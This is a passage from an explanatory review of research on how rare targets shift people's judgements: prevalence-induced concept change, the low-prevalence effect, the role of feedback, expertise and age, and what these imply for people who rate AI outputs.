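Such a short memory can produce a shift that lasts for hundreds of trials because, while blue dots are rare, nearly every new dot is purple and keeps the recent average low. Suppose the boundary moves half as far from 50 as the average of the recent dots does. When blue dots are common, the average and the boundary both stay near 50. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the average is about 28 and the boundary falls to 39. The student's own answers, now mostly "not blue", pull the boundary part of the way back up.

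Such runs also happen by chance when prevalence is stable. A student who sees equal numbers of blue and purple dots will sometimes get five purple ones in a row, and her next judgement shows how strongly the run influences her. Wilson estimated these influences from behaviour under stable prevalence and used them to predict how large the shift would be when prevalence fell. The predictions matched well enough for him to propose that sequential effects are the mechanism. If he is right, the same small influences operate whether or not targets are rare, but in a balanced series they cancel out.

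Lin and Little describe the push in more detail in *Further tests of sequence-sensitive models in a modified Garner task*. In the experiments they discuss, people sort items into two categories with a definite boundary. An item close to the boundary becomes harder to classify if the item before it came from the far end of the same category, because the two look so different that the second seems to belong on the other side. Most bluish-purple dots are in this position when blue dots are rare, since they follow a plainly purple one. In the opposite effect, a close neighbour from the other category pulls the item towards it.

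In Wilson's model, only the dots change when prevalence falls, so the weights should stay the same. But Devine and colleagues found a higher weight on past answers in the group for whom blue became rare, even though they had assigned people to the two groups at random. Perhaps people repeat themselves more when the series is lopsided, or the fitting procedure mistakes a long series of correct "not blue" answers for repetition. If the first explanation is right, some of the behaviour changes with prevalence and can't be predicted from a session where prevalence is stable.

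Devine and colleagues compared sixty people aged 60 or over with sixty younger adults, and the results give the model some support. The older group's judgements of the dots shifted less. They also put more weight on their past answers (0.69 against 0.65), which in the model steadies judgement. The gap is small, and Devine and colleagues claim only that it may explain part of the age difference. The older group also shifted less when judging the research proposals, but the fitted weights did not differ between the ages. So the model did not explain the age difference for texts, which are what most raters of AI outputs judge.

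Texts also take longer to judge than dots. Devine and colleagues put the time between items in the 2018 experiments at about 850 milliseconds for dots and 5 seconds for proposals, and they mention Wilson's remark that the proposals produced the smallest effect. It is an open question whether an item's influence fades with the number of items that follow or with the seconds that pass. If it fades with time, the last answer may have little influence on a rater who spends ten minutes on each chatbot answer. Her threshold could still move if she ranks answers against everything she has read that month.

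Wilson's model and range-frequency theory therefore make different predictions about recovery. If a rater goes back to a batch full of serious errors, her old threshold should return within a dozen or so answers under Wilson's model, because its memory is short. Under range-frequency theory, recovery should take much longer if she ranks each answer against a long history. The two also make different predictions about the stretched scale. Raising the top from 100 to 200 lifts the average dot only from 28 to 31, which under the half-point rule moves the boundary from 39 to 40.5. Wilson's model would need a different rule, or a different way of measuring colour, to explain a complete disappearance of the effect.

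### Setting the criterion anew after each item

Wilson's two opposing influences resemble those in the older criterion-setting theory, which Treisman and Williams published in 1984 to explain why people's answers in perception experiments depend on the preceding trials. In their theory, a person begins with a reference criterion and, after each item, makes two small adjustments that fade over time. One moves the criterion towards recent items, so that it can still divide them. The other moves it to make repeating the last answer more likely, which makes sense when things tend to stay the same.

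When most dots are purple, the first adjustment moves the criterion towards purple, so more dots count as blue. If a student kept her boundary at 50, about 94% of her answers would be "not blue", and they would give almost no information about how the dots differ. A lower boundary makes her answers more informative. Albrecht and Spektor connect flexible boundaries with efficient coding, the idea that the mind uses its limited precision where most items fall.

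The theories are hard to tell apart using only the dot experiments. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the shift in two experiments and compared models of it. Both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could predict the shift's size and its course over time. To separate them, experimenters would have to vary the order of the dots, their range and the time between trials, and see which theory's predictions fail.

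### Keeping count of one's own answers

Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler idea. A student who gets no feedback still knows what she has answered. If she notices that she is pressing "not blue" more and more, and assumes that the dots haven't changed much, she may correct for it by pressing "blue" more readily. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, similarly suggests that people searching for rare targets without feedback may come to believe that they are missing some. (When people are told about their errors, they have a different quantity to monitor, and the effect can reverse.)

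This explanation seems natural for paid work. A rater whose job is to find flaws and who has found none all morning may well start to wonder whether she is paying attention. She might also worry about how an empty report will look, a pressure the Harvard students who judged dots did not have.

The idea that people correct for a run of "not blue" answers conflicts with Wilson's model in one respect. It implies that past answers make the opposite answer more likely, whereas in his model they make the same answer more likely. Both effects could occur, but over different timescales. A student might tend to repeat her answer from one dot to the next and still feel, after a hundred dots, that she has said "blue" too rarely. Wilson's model has no term for this kind of long-run count.

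The 2018 experiments don't fit the account perfectly either. In Study 2, the experimenters warned some students that the mix would change. Those students had a good reason not to be surprised by their own "not blue" answers, but their judgements shifted anyway. Knowing that the mix will change may not stop someone from feeling that her answers are out of balance, but if a mistaken belief in a steady mix were the whole cause, the warning should have greatly reduced the shift.

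### Does the dot look different?

So far, "the threshold moves" could mean three things. The purple dots may come to look bluer. They may look the same while the student's idea of blue widens. Or both may stay the same while she becomes more willing to press the key.

Key presses alone can't separate these explanations, and signal detection measures don't help much. Lyu and colleagues found that d' stayed largely unchanged while c moved, which rules out a general loss of the ability to tell blue from purple. But c would also move if all the dots looked bluer by the same amount.

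Mühlbauer tried to avoid the problem with a further task that left out the word "blue". People judged only how similar colours were, in sets of three, without sorting them into categories. A computer can use such answers to draw a map that places similar colours close together. In one condition the colours came equally from both categories, and in the other 90% came from one of them. The maps differed, so the mix of colours had changed how similar the colours seemed.

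Range-frequency theory predicts this. With even prevalence, dots at 25 and 45 differ in J by 0.20. When only 6% of dots lie above 50, they differ by 0.29, because more dots then rank between them. The difference between blue dots at 60 and 80 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11. People should therefore find the common purples easier to tell apart and the rare blues more alike. Mühlbauer's conference abstract gives neither the direction nor the size of the change, so it does not confirm these figures.

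Still, a readiness to press the "blue" key can't explain the result of a task that had no such key. The way people see the colours, or the way they compare them, must have changed as well. This could partly be the eye adjusting to a long series of purples. That can't explain the shift for the written research proposals in Study 7, so judgments of the dots and the proposals may shift for somewhat different reasons.

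If judgements of similarity between texts shift too, the change could affect comparisons between AI answers as well as flaw counts, even though choosing the better of two answers needs no threshold. A rater who has seen only good answers for months might see a bigger difference between two mild flaws than she used to, and form a firm preference where she once saw a tie. No experiment described here tested this with texts.

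Perhaps "threshold" is also the wrong description of how people judge. In the experiments that Lin and Little discuss, a model with a boundary that shifts after each item predicts that near and far preceding items from the same category have the same effect, but for most people the effects differed. A model in which people compare each item with remembered examples did better, and Lin and Little reached the same conclusion from four new experiments. A person who judges by comparison with examples has no threshold to move, but her answers still produce a response curve whose 50% point shifts. The flaw threshold therefore remains a useful measure of a rater's behavior under either model.

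People also differ in how far they shift, which may depend partly on how sure they are of the original category. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort fictional characters into two types, "Bouba" and "Kiki", and rate their confidence. In one group, Boubas then fell from 50% to 10% of the characters. People who had been more confident before the drop were less likely to call a Kiki a Bouba afterward.

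Ammalainen and Eppinger suggest that confidence may mediate the effect, but people who are better at telling the two types apart would also be more confident and make fewer such errors. The finding still fits with Study 3, where the chance of a prize reduced the shift. None of the formulas above includes a term for a person's certainty or effort.

### A small neural network

Albrecht and Spektor asked whether a simple learning system would show the effect, since that would mean it could be explained without anything peculiar to humans. Most standard models of categorisation, including those based on reinforcement learning, do not show it and tend to favour whichever category has become common. When blue is rare, a system that learns by reducing its errors tends to answer "not blue", which is the sensible guess.

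Albrecht and Spektor used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence and carries some information from each step to the next. Because it can take earlier items into account, they considered it close to range-frequency theory and so a reasonable candidate for showing the effect. Their network had a single recurrent unit. It read five numbers between 0 and 1 and classified the last one as category 0 or 1. In the version they report, it also predicted the category of the next number. The correct category was probabilistic, so numbers well above 0.5 were almost always in category 1 and numbers close to 0.5 could be in either.

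In the training that imitated the human experiments, the first 500 numbers were evenly spread, and 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half of the range. The researchers trained the network on the correct categories, then tested it without further feedback on a balanced set and on one where the upper category was rare.

For the rare category, Albrecht and Spektor report recall, which is the hit rate, and precision, which is the share of the items the network put in the category that belonged there. A network that widened the rare category as people do would have high recall and low precision. Theirs had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.99, so it missed many members of the rare category but hardly ever added an item wrongly. They conclude that it was biased towards the common category. Larger networks and longer sequences gave the same pattern.

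The size of this bias is doubtful. If 90% of the test numbers came from the lower half, a strict division at 0.5 would put about 100 of the 999 in the rare category, but the results table has 161. The probabilistic labels would put about 155 there, because some numbers just below 0.5 get the label 1 by chance. If the test used those labels, a network with its boundary fixed at 0.5 would miss all of those numbers and have a recall of about 0.60, so almost the reported recall could occur without any shift. The network's precision would be about 0.93, so the reported 0.99 may still indicate a slight bias towards the common category.

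On either reading, the network did not widen the rare category, so memory for a few recent items was not enough to produce the human effect in it. This doesn't refute Wilson's model, because in his formula past items push judgement away from themselves, whereas the LSTM had to learn how to use them. Nothing in its training would have taught it this push, since the earlier numbers did not help to classify the current one. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that people may have some additional mechanism, such as internal feedback or expectations from earlier experience.

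They also acknowledge that more complex architectures might behave differently. A single unit that sorts numbers is very different from a large language model, so the simulation is poor evidence about whether developers can avoid drift by having such a model grade outputs instead of people. A language model that grades each answer in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to compare it with, so rarity in the series can't affect its grades in the ways described here. But a model that grades hundreds of answers in a single conversation has the earlier ones in its context, and it learned from text by people whose own standards may shift.

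## When does rarity make people flag more, and when does it make them miss more?

Of the factors psychologists have tested, feedback seems to have the most influence on whether rarity makes people flag more or miss more. When targets become rare, people who learn after each judgement whether they were right usually become more cautious about saying yes and miss more targets. People who get no feedback may say yes more readily, as the students did in the 2018 experiments, but with some kinds of material they hardly change at all. There is far more evidence for the cautious shift, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

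### Rare targets in luggage and mammograms

Airport screeners and radiologists mostly look at bags and images with nothing wrong in them. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated such work in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, like items in an X-rayed suitcase. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1% in this kind of artificial baggage screening, the miss rate rose fourfold (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

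*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists in a real clinic miss more cancers when cancers are rare. The researchers gradually added 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, according to the news report *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the test session (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, 2013). The images were the same, so easier cancers can't explain the difference. The setting might explain part of it, since radiologists may look harder in a test session than during a normal working day.

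In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, searchers' criterion was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative when targets were rare, but their sensitivity (d') did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

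Rarity does not always make people miss more. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found that neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall.

Searchers may also miss rare targets because they stop looking too soon. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and one for how long she searches before giving up. A single dot in the middle of a screen needs no searching, so only the evidence threshold should matter there.

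### The same dots with and without feedback

The Harvard students in the 2018 experiments shifted in the opposite direction when blue dots became rare. Lyu and colleagues suspected that this happened because the students received no feedback. They rejected the more obvious explanation, that searching a crowded picture is different from judging a single item, because older vigilance experiments and their own pilot experiments had produced the low-prevalence effect with single items too.

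They tested 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51, excluding those who, for example, gave the same answer to every dot. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. Feedback came first for 25 of the 51 and second for the other 26. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range. That share dropped to 10% for the remaining 400, without warning.

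When blue dots became rare, people's criterion for calling a dot blue became more conservative with feedback and more liberal without it. The same people's response curve shifted to the right with feedback and to the left without it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either condition, and the order of the conditions did not change the direction of either shift.

In the pilot, the shift towards caution was about twice as large as the shift in the other direction (Cohen's d of 1.2 versus 0.6). The leftward shift was also harder to see in 12 of the 51 people, whose answers were less consistent. But it no longer depended on just a few judgements, because each person saw about 40 dots from the blue half at low prevalence in each condition, or about 2,000 across the group, compared with about 120 in the last stretch of Study 1.

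The experiment had no group for whom the share of blue dots stayed at 50%, and low prevalence always came after high prevalence within a condition, so practice or fatigue might have contributed to either shift. This is unlikely for the dots without feedback, because judgments did not drift in the 2018 groups for whom prevalence stayed stable. For the dots with feedback, the best evidence against it comes from later experiments in which low prevalence sometimes came first and people were still more cautious when prevalence was low.

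At low prevalence, people given feedback also sometimes answered "not blue" to even the bluest dots, which a shift in the middle of the colour range can't easily explain. They answered about 31 milliseconds faster than at high prevalence, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that they had partly traded accuracy for speed. People who are used to answering "no" can therefore miss even obvious targets.

They also tried changing the colours to red and green, using textures instead of plain dots, letting people respond only to targets, and showing or withholding examples. None of these changes reversed the effect.

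### Rounded and bumpy shapes

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 new people, using shapes that ranged in ten steps from very bumpy ("Kiki") to very rounded ("Bouba"). They defined the five most rounded types as Boubas, described both categories in writing and showed a few clear examples. People then judged whether each shape was a Bouba, again with and without feedback, while the share of Boubas fell from 50% to 10%.

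With feedback, people became more cautious whichever condition came first. Without feedback, the result depended on the order. People who started without feedback called more shapes Boubas when Boubas became rare, as with the dots. People who had already done the condition with feedback did not widen the category. They began the second condition about as cautious as they had ended the first, even though half the shapes were Boubas again, and stayed that way.

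Sensitivity fell slightly in some comparisons, for example from a d' of 2.59 to 2.33 in people who started with feedback. This drop was small compared with the changes in criterion.

The order matters for anyone who trains raters, because training usually includes corrections and the job that follows often does not. In the Bouba experiment, a few hundred corrected judgements suppressed the widening over the next 600. In the experiment with dots, people who started with feedback also began the uncorrected condition more cautiously, but their idea of blue still widened when blue became rare. Perhaps people need corrections more for an unfamiliar category such as Bouba, and so rely on them longer, but the experiments did not test this.

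### Watching one's answers or one's errors

Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback keep track of how often they answer yes, which leads them to flag more when targets become rare. In this explanation, people who get feedback can also track their errors, which push them to flag less.

Suppose a rater flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 answers are flawed, she misses 10 flawed answers, wrongly flags 10 sound ones and flags 50 answers in total. If only 10 are flawed and she judges as before, she misses 2, wrongly flags 18 and flags 26 in total.

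With feedback, she learns that nine in ten of her errors are now false alarms, so she becomes more cautious about flagging. Without feedback, she notices only that her flags have fallen from 50 to 26. If she suspects she has become too lenient, she starts to flag more. The table shows what would happen if she fully corrected for the drop while her d' stayed the same.

| What she does when 10 of 100 answers are flawed | c | Flawed answers flagged (of 10) | Sound answers flagged (of 90) | Total errors |
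|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as before | 0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Evens out misses and false alarms | +0.78 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Gets back to 50 flags | −0.72 | 9.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 |

The cautious rater makes less than half as many errors as before but misses almost half of the flawed answers. To make as few errors as possible, she would have to be even more cautious (a c of about 1.3), and she would then miss about two-thirds of them. So the low-prevalence effect is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not if a miss is much worse, as it is with a cancer or an AI answer that contains a dangerous dose.

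The experiments support the role of feedback better than they support this explanation of it, because nobody measured what people were paying attention to. A simpler explanation, that feedback just teaches people where the experimenters drew the line between blue and not blue, doesn't fit the results. If it were right, the curve should have settled at that line and stayed there when blue dots became rare, but it moved past the line. People must also have responded to how rare the blue dots were, or to the errors that this rarity produced.

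### Skin lesions and the next day's judgements

Judging dots and invented shapes is a poor stand-in for professional judgement. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used photographs of skin lesions that were either melanomas, a form of skin cancer, or harmless moles. In six days, 803 people made more than 300,000 judgements through a phone app for labelling medical images. They worked in blocks of 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas, with or without feedback after each answer.

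With feedback, people were clearly more reluctant to call a spot a melanoma in the blocks where melanomas were rare. Without feedback, the criterion moved slightly the other way, from 0.34 to 0.31, but this could easily be chance. The short blocks may have been a poor test of concept change, since prevalence did not fall within a block. Earlier blocks with feedback might also have suppressed the widening of the concept, as with the Boubas, but Wolfe still found no sign of widening when looking only at each person's first block.

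People could do several blocks in the app, often on different days, so Wolfe could measure how one block affected the next. People were less ready to say "melanoma" after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and readier to say it after a block with feedback and many. These after-effects were small to medium (Cohen's d between 0.2 and 0.5). They lasted through all 80 images of the next block and did not measurably fade with the time between blocks, even when that was more than a day. Wolfe compares this to education, because people retained what they had learned from one day to the next.

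Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block. This would fit Robert Wilson's model of the dots task, in which an answer's influence fades after a few trials, but it is weak evidence for that model because people without feedback had hardly shifted, so there was little to carry over.

Wolfe found the same pattern at every level of expertise, from people with no medical experience to the 54 doctors, though the comparisons within each group were noisy. Medical students performed best, with a higher d' than the doctors. Only one of the doctors was a dermatologist, so the result is weak evidence about people who diagnose skin cancer for a living.

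### Blood cells judged by novices and experts

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) provides a better test of expertise. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells, often a sign of leukaemia. The researchers used 748 images that three specialists had classified and rated for difficulty. They analysed data from 25 novices, who first had to pass a short training session, and 21 professionals who examine blood samples at work, mostly medical technologists. Everyone judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without. In each condition, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 cells and 20% of the rest.

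With feedback, both professionals and novices became more reluctant to say "blast" when blast cells became rare. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The professionals' criterion moved from 0.37 to 0.31 if they did the no-feedback condition first and from 0.55 to 0.51 if they did it second. The novices' moved from 0.04 to −0.09 and from 0.89 to 0.91, respectively. Three of the four changes were towards saying "blast" more readily, but the groups of 9 to 13 people could have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

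The novices' 0.89 again shows how long the effect of feedback lasts. They had just finished a stretch with few blast cells. Half the cells were now blasts, but nothing indicated the change to them, and their criterion did not change significantly over the next 120 cells.

Expertise may make the cautious shift smaller, but it does not remove or reverse it. The professionals were more accurate than the novices (about 80% against 68%), and direct comparisons found that feedback shifted their criterion less, in both orders. But in a regression that included expertise, feedback and prevalence together, the professionals' shift was not significantly smaller. Feedback shifted the criterion both for professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 samples a year and for those who reviewed fewer than 500. In the pooled search experiments, Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between professionals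 and novices.

Unlike the novices, the professionals leaned towards "not a blast" even before any feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the professionals brought this caution from jobs in which blast cells are uncommon, though nobody knows how common such cells were in their daily work.

### Knowing that targets are rare

The radiologists in the breast-screening clinic missed many cancers, although clinics rarely give them immediate feedback. But they know that cancer is rare, and this knowledge may have the same effect as feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment with blood cells in which the experimenters gave no feedback but announced the share of blast cells before each block. Both novices and experts became more cautious when that share was low.

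This makes Study 2 of the 2018 experiments harder to explain. Its students also knew that blue dots would become less common, but they called more dots blue. Perhaps "less common" was too vague to act on. Or perhaps knowing the rate only helps when there is a fact to guess at. If a cell is hard to identify and few cells are blasts, "not a blast" is the better guess. But a student looking at a bluish-purple dot can see its colour clearly and only has to decide what to call it.

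Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe draw a similar distinction in their review of earlier work. They find that widening is robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard for what counts as one. With a clearer standard, the results vary. Three groups of researchers had people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. One group found a liberal shift, another a small one and the third none. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners who got no feedback did not shift in either direction. No experiment has yet compared clear and unclear standards directly, so this distinction comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

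### Searching without feedback

Cox tested the role of feedback in a standard search task, in which people look for a letter T among Ls. In one experiment, 106 people got feedback after every trial. They missed more Ts and gave up sooner when 20% of the displays contained a T than when 80% did. In a second experiment, 98 people did the same task without feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or on how long they searched, but when Ts were rare, they reported more Ts that weren't there.

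Cox interprets these false alarms as concept change. That may be too broad a use of the term, because a T and an L are easy to tell apart, and someone who reports a T where there is none may be guessing that she has overlooked one. A more liberal criterion should also have reduced misses, but they didn't reliably fall. The work is so far a conference abstract that doesn't report effect sizes, and it compares two separate experiments.

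The pooled data suggest that rare targets still make people cautious when they search without feedback, but less so than with it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a shift almost one standard deviation larger than no feedback. The average shift over all studies was 1.8, so the average without feedback must have been roughly 0.8 at least, also in the cautious direction. People without feedback may have learned from the instructions or practice trials that targets would be rare. They may also have stopped searching sooner, which produces misses even if their idea of what counts as a target stays the same.

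Feedback given only at the end of a block did not enlarge the shift, but all the estimates for it came from a single publication. This lack of evidence matters because many workers receive a weekly or monthly accuracy report and no corrections in between.

### Which direction to expect

The table combines these results into predictions for when prevalence falls. Where the evidence is mixed, the prediction is only the likelier direction.

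| Condition | Expected change when targets become rare | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every judgement | Fewer yes answers, more misses | Dots and shapes (Lyu and colleagues), skin lesions (Wolfe), blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe), search (Caruso and colleagues; Cox) |
| No feedback, unclear standard, rate unknown | More yes answers | Dots; shapes if people had no feedback beforehand (Lyu and colleagues) |
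| No feedback, clearer standard, rate unknown | Little change, perhaps slightly more yes answers | Skin lesions (Wolfe), blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe) |
| No feedback, people know that targets are rare | Fewer yes answers, more misses, if the standard is fairly clear | Mammograms (Evans and colleagues), blood cells with announced rates |
| No feedback, but recent feedback on a series with few targets | Cautious from the start, with less widening or none | Shapes (Lyu and colleagues), blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe) |
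| Search through a complex display without feedback | Mixed: a smaller shift towards caution, or more false alarms | Pooled studies (Caruso and colleagues), letters (Cox) |

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying their results to people who rate AI outputs is inference. Raters who seldom learn whether their judgements were right have mainly their own earlier flags to guide them. They also have no clear standard for what counts as a needless caveat or a preachy tone. In this they resemble the students who judged dots, so they will probably start to flag milder cases as flaws become rare.

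The standard is clear for an invented court case or a wrong sum, and the rater probably knows from experience that the newer model seldom makes such mistakes. This makes her more like a radiologist in a screening clinic. She also has to find the error somewhere in a long answer and may stop checking too soon. The same rater could therefore flag more trivial flaws and miss more of the serious errors, and her total number of flags would not reveal either change.

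For trained raters, the prediction that they will flag more trivial flaws is the less certain one. Professionals who judged blood cells without feedback did not shift significantly, and a good rubric might make the standard for tone clear enough that raters don't shift either. Much may also depend on a rater's training. If she was corrected while practising on a batch with many flaws, she may start the job readier to flag than if the batch had few. Correcting her on the job might stop her from flagging trivial flaws, but while serious errors are rare, it could also make her miss more of them.

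## How well does the effect hold for other concepts and other people?

Psychologists have found the effect in judgements of bodies, symptoms and news stories as well as dots, faces and research proposals. But most of these extensions rest on one study each, and the measured shifts tend to be small or uncertain. Older people seem to shift less than younger ones. At least two attempts to repeat published findings have failed, though neither is strong evidence against the effect.

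### Women's bodies

Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) asked in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women’s Judgments* whether seeing many thin bodies changes what women count as overweight. They analysed online answers from 419 women aged 18 to 28, who each judged 800 computer-generated female bodies as "overweight" or "not overweight". For 206 of the women, half the bodies came from the thinner half of the picture set throughout the task. For the other 213, that share rose from 50% to 94%.

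The women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call average bodies overweight. For example, one body had a body mass index (BMI) of 23.35, which is within the normal range. These women called it overweight 11% of the time in the first 200 trials and 25% of the time in the last 200. In the stable group, the rate went from 8% to 9%.

This example is based on very few judgements. The body was in the heavier half, which had become rare. Clearer Thinking counted 80 appearances of it among the 42,600 pictures the group saw in the last 200 trials, so the 25% represents 20 answers. Devine and colleagues describe it as a quarter of the participants, but only about one woman in three would have seen that body at all in those trials.

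Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment with 201 women in 2024 and found no significant effect. The coefficient for the product of group, trial and body size was 3.85 in the original (95% interval 3.10 to 4.61) and 0.53 in the repeat (−0.38 to 1.43). Clearer Thinking blames a design flaw that both experiments share. Women disagreed mainly about bodies with a BMI between about 23 and 32, and all of these bodies were in the half that became rare. In the 2018 experiments with dots, the shades that people disagreed about were mostly purple, so they became more common as blue dots became rarer.

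A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because it would normally produce a wide interval that included the original result, and this interval ends far below 3.10. But the coefficient is a poor measure of a moved threshold because, as with the dots, it also depends on how steep the response curve is. Here, that steepness depends partly on very heavy bodies that the women rarely saw. The statistical model also assumes that body size affects every woman's answers equally strongly, which can make the intervals too narrow. The raw percentages from the last 200 trials differ much less between the two experiments.

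| BMI of the body | Original, thin bodies more common | Original, stable | Repeat, thin bodies more common | Repeat, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.35 | 25.0% | 9.8% | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| 25.37 | 28.4% | 21.8% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| 27.37 | 43.8% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
| 29.57 | 53.8% | 52.1% | 68.6% | 52.9% |
| 31.84 | 61.5% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 58.7% |
| Average | 42.5% | 35.1% | 44.2% | 36.6% |

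Averaged over these five bodies, the gap between the groups was 7.4 percentage points in the original experiment and 7.6 in the repeat. The table covers only the end of the session, so some of that gap may have existed from the start. The repeat's figures for the changed group also come from only 204 answers. A shift of a few percentage points is plausible, but neither experiment firmly establishes it.

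Devine and colleagues also expected the women to apply the stricter standard to themselves. Before and after the task, each woman picked the picture that most resembled her own body and said whether it was overweight. Seeing more thin bodies did not make the women more likely to call their own bodies overweight, and they picked slightly thinner pictures afterwards. A shift in the standard for one series of judgements may therefore not carry over to a closely related judgement.

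### Men's bodies

In *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2024) tested 164 young men online. As muscular bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average male bodies to be non-muscular, but they showed no such shift when judging whether bodies were overweight. Albrecht and Spektor cite this study but leave out the muscularity result. They write that the effect seems to occur in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and they take this as a sign that social norms influence it.

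So men's bodies are not an exception to the effect, though the difference between the two traits is still unexplained. A theory based only on an item's range and rank predicts a shift for both. Perhaps people's standards for muscularity are looser, or the media have made it matter more to young men. A picture set with too few ambiguous bodies can also hide a shift, as the women's experiment showed. We can't tell from these two studies whether men and women differ in general, because the women judged women and the men judged men.

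### Symptoms, news stories and gender

Speerforck and colleagues ran the study most similar to the 2018 experiment with research proposals. They first had 1,031 people in Germany rate how far short statements about a person described mental illness, then kept the 240 statements that the raters disagreed about least. One statement that clearly described illness was about a person who can't tell what is real from what is in their mind. An ambiguous statement was about someone who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw, and a healthy one was about someone who smacks their lips while eating.

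The experimenters then had 138 students, none of them studying medicine or psychology, decide whether each statement was part of a mental illness. A third of the statements were clear cases throughout the session for 71 students, while that share fell to about 4% for the other 67. Over the session, the odds of a "yes" answer rose by a factor of 1.66 in the second group relative to the first.

If this factor covers the whole session, as the model's other coefficients suggest, it would raise "yes" answers to an evenly divisive statement from 50% to 62%. Given the reported standard error, the 62% could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%. This is more direct evidence of a moved threshold than the coefficients from 2018, because the factor comes from the product of group and time alone and therefore reflects a purely sideways shift.

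The evidence is still thin. The p-value was 0.02, and Speerforck and colleagues calculated that their experiment had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The students for whom clear cases became rare also seem to have started slightly less likely to say "yes" than the stable group and ended only slightly more likely, at roughly 54% against 50% for the same divisive statement. Part of the rise could therefore be a chance difference at the start that later faded.

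According to Devine and colleagues, Levari's 2022 paper on range-frequency theory also found the effect when people judged whether news stories were true. News stories are closer to what raters of AI outputs judge, so if the finding holds up, a rater's standard for plausibility could shift as well as her standard for tone.

The evidence on gender is harder to interpret. In *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, an undated abstract, 300 people judged how masculine or feminine faces or objects were. They saw only masculine examples, only feminine ones or both. People who saw mostly one kind rated the examples as less stereotypical than people who saw an equal mix. In a second task, people who had seen only masculine examples also rated neutral behaviour as warmer and less dominant.

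This resembles prevalence-induced concept change, since a masculine face seems less masculine when many other faces are masculine too. But the abstract compares groups with different exposure and doesn't report a shift over time as the mix changes, and it gives no effect sizes. The second task is more interesting because the exposure seems to have affected a different kind of judgement, whereas the women in the body experiment did not apply their shifted standard to themselves.

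### Age, confidence and care

In 2020, Devine and colleagues compared older adults, whose average age was about 70, with younger adults, whose average age was about 22. When blue dots became rare, the share of "blue" answers for the dot a third of the way from purple to blue rose from 30% to 58% among the older adults, about half the percentage-point rise among the younger adults.

With research proposals, the effect was statistically significant only in the younger adults (a coefficient of 1.19, against 0.21 in the older ones). The share of younger adults who rejected one dubious proposal rose from 33% early in the session to 50% near the end. This is a single example, but it shows that the shift for texts isn't always tiny.

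Older people were more inclined to repeat their earlier answers in the dots task, and they also took about 0.2 seconds longer per dot and 2.4 seconds longer per proposal. Devine and colleagues suggest that the extra time between items might weaken the effect, or that older people might be answering more carefully. The study also can't show that concepts become more rigid with age, because it compared people from different generations at a single point in time.

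Confidence may matter too. Ammalainen and Eppinger tested it partly because earlier research had found older adults overconfident in their decisions. Besides the link between early confidence and fewer later false alarms, they found the same link for each person's "decision boundary", roughly the amount of evidence she gathers before she answers either way. (This differs from the criterion, which favours one answer over the other.)

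A similar model of the men's judgements supported this, attributing their shift to less cautious responding. These findings, along with the smaller effect among the students who could win a prize in 2018, suggest that careful judgement reduces the shift. However, none of the studies of age, confidence or men's bodies tested this by making people slow down, and careful people may differ from hasty ones in other ways.

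Employers may find it hard to screen for raters whose standards don't shift. In the women's experiment, participants differed considerably in how much their judgements changed, but questionnaires about eating, body image and psychological symptoms did not predict who would change most. Devine and colleagues tested each woman only once, so they could not tell whether the size of her change reflected a lasting trait or her mood that day.

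### Has anyone replicated the original experiments?

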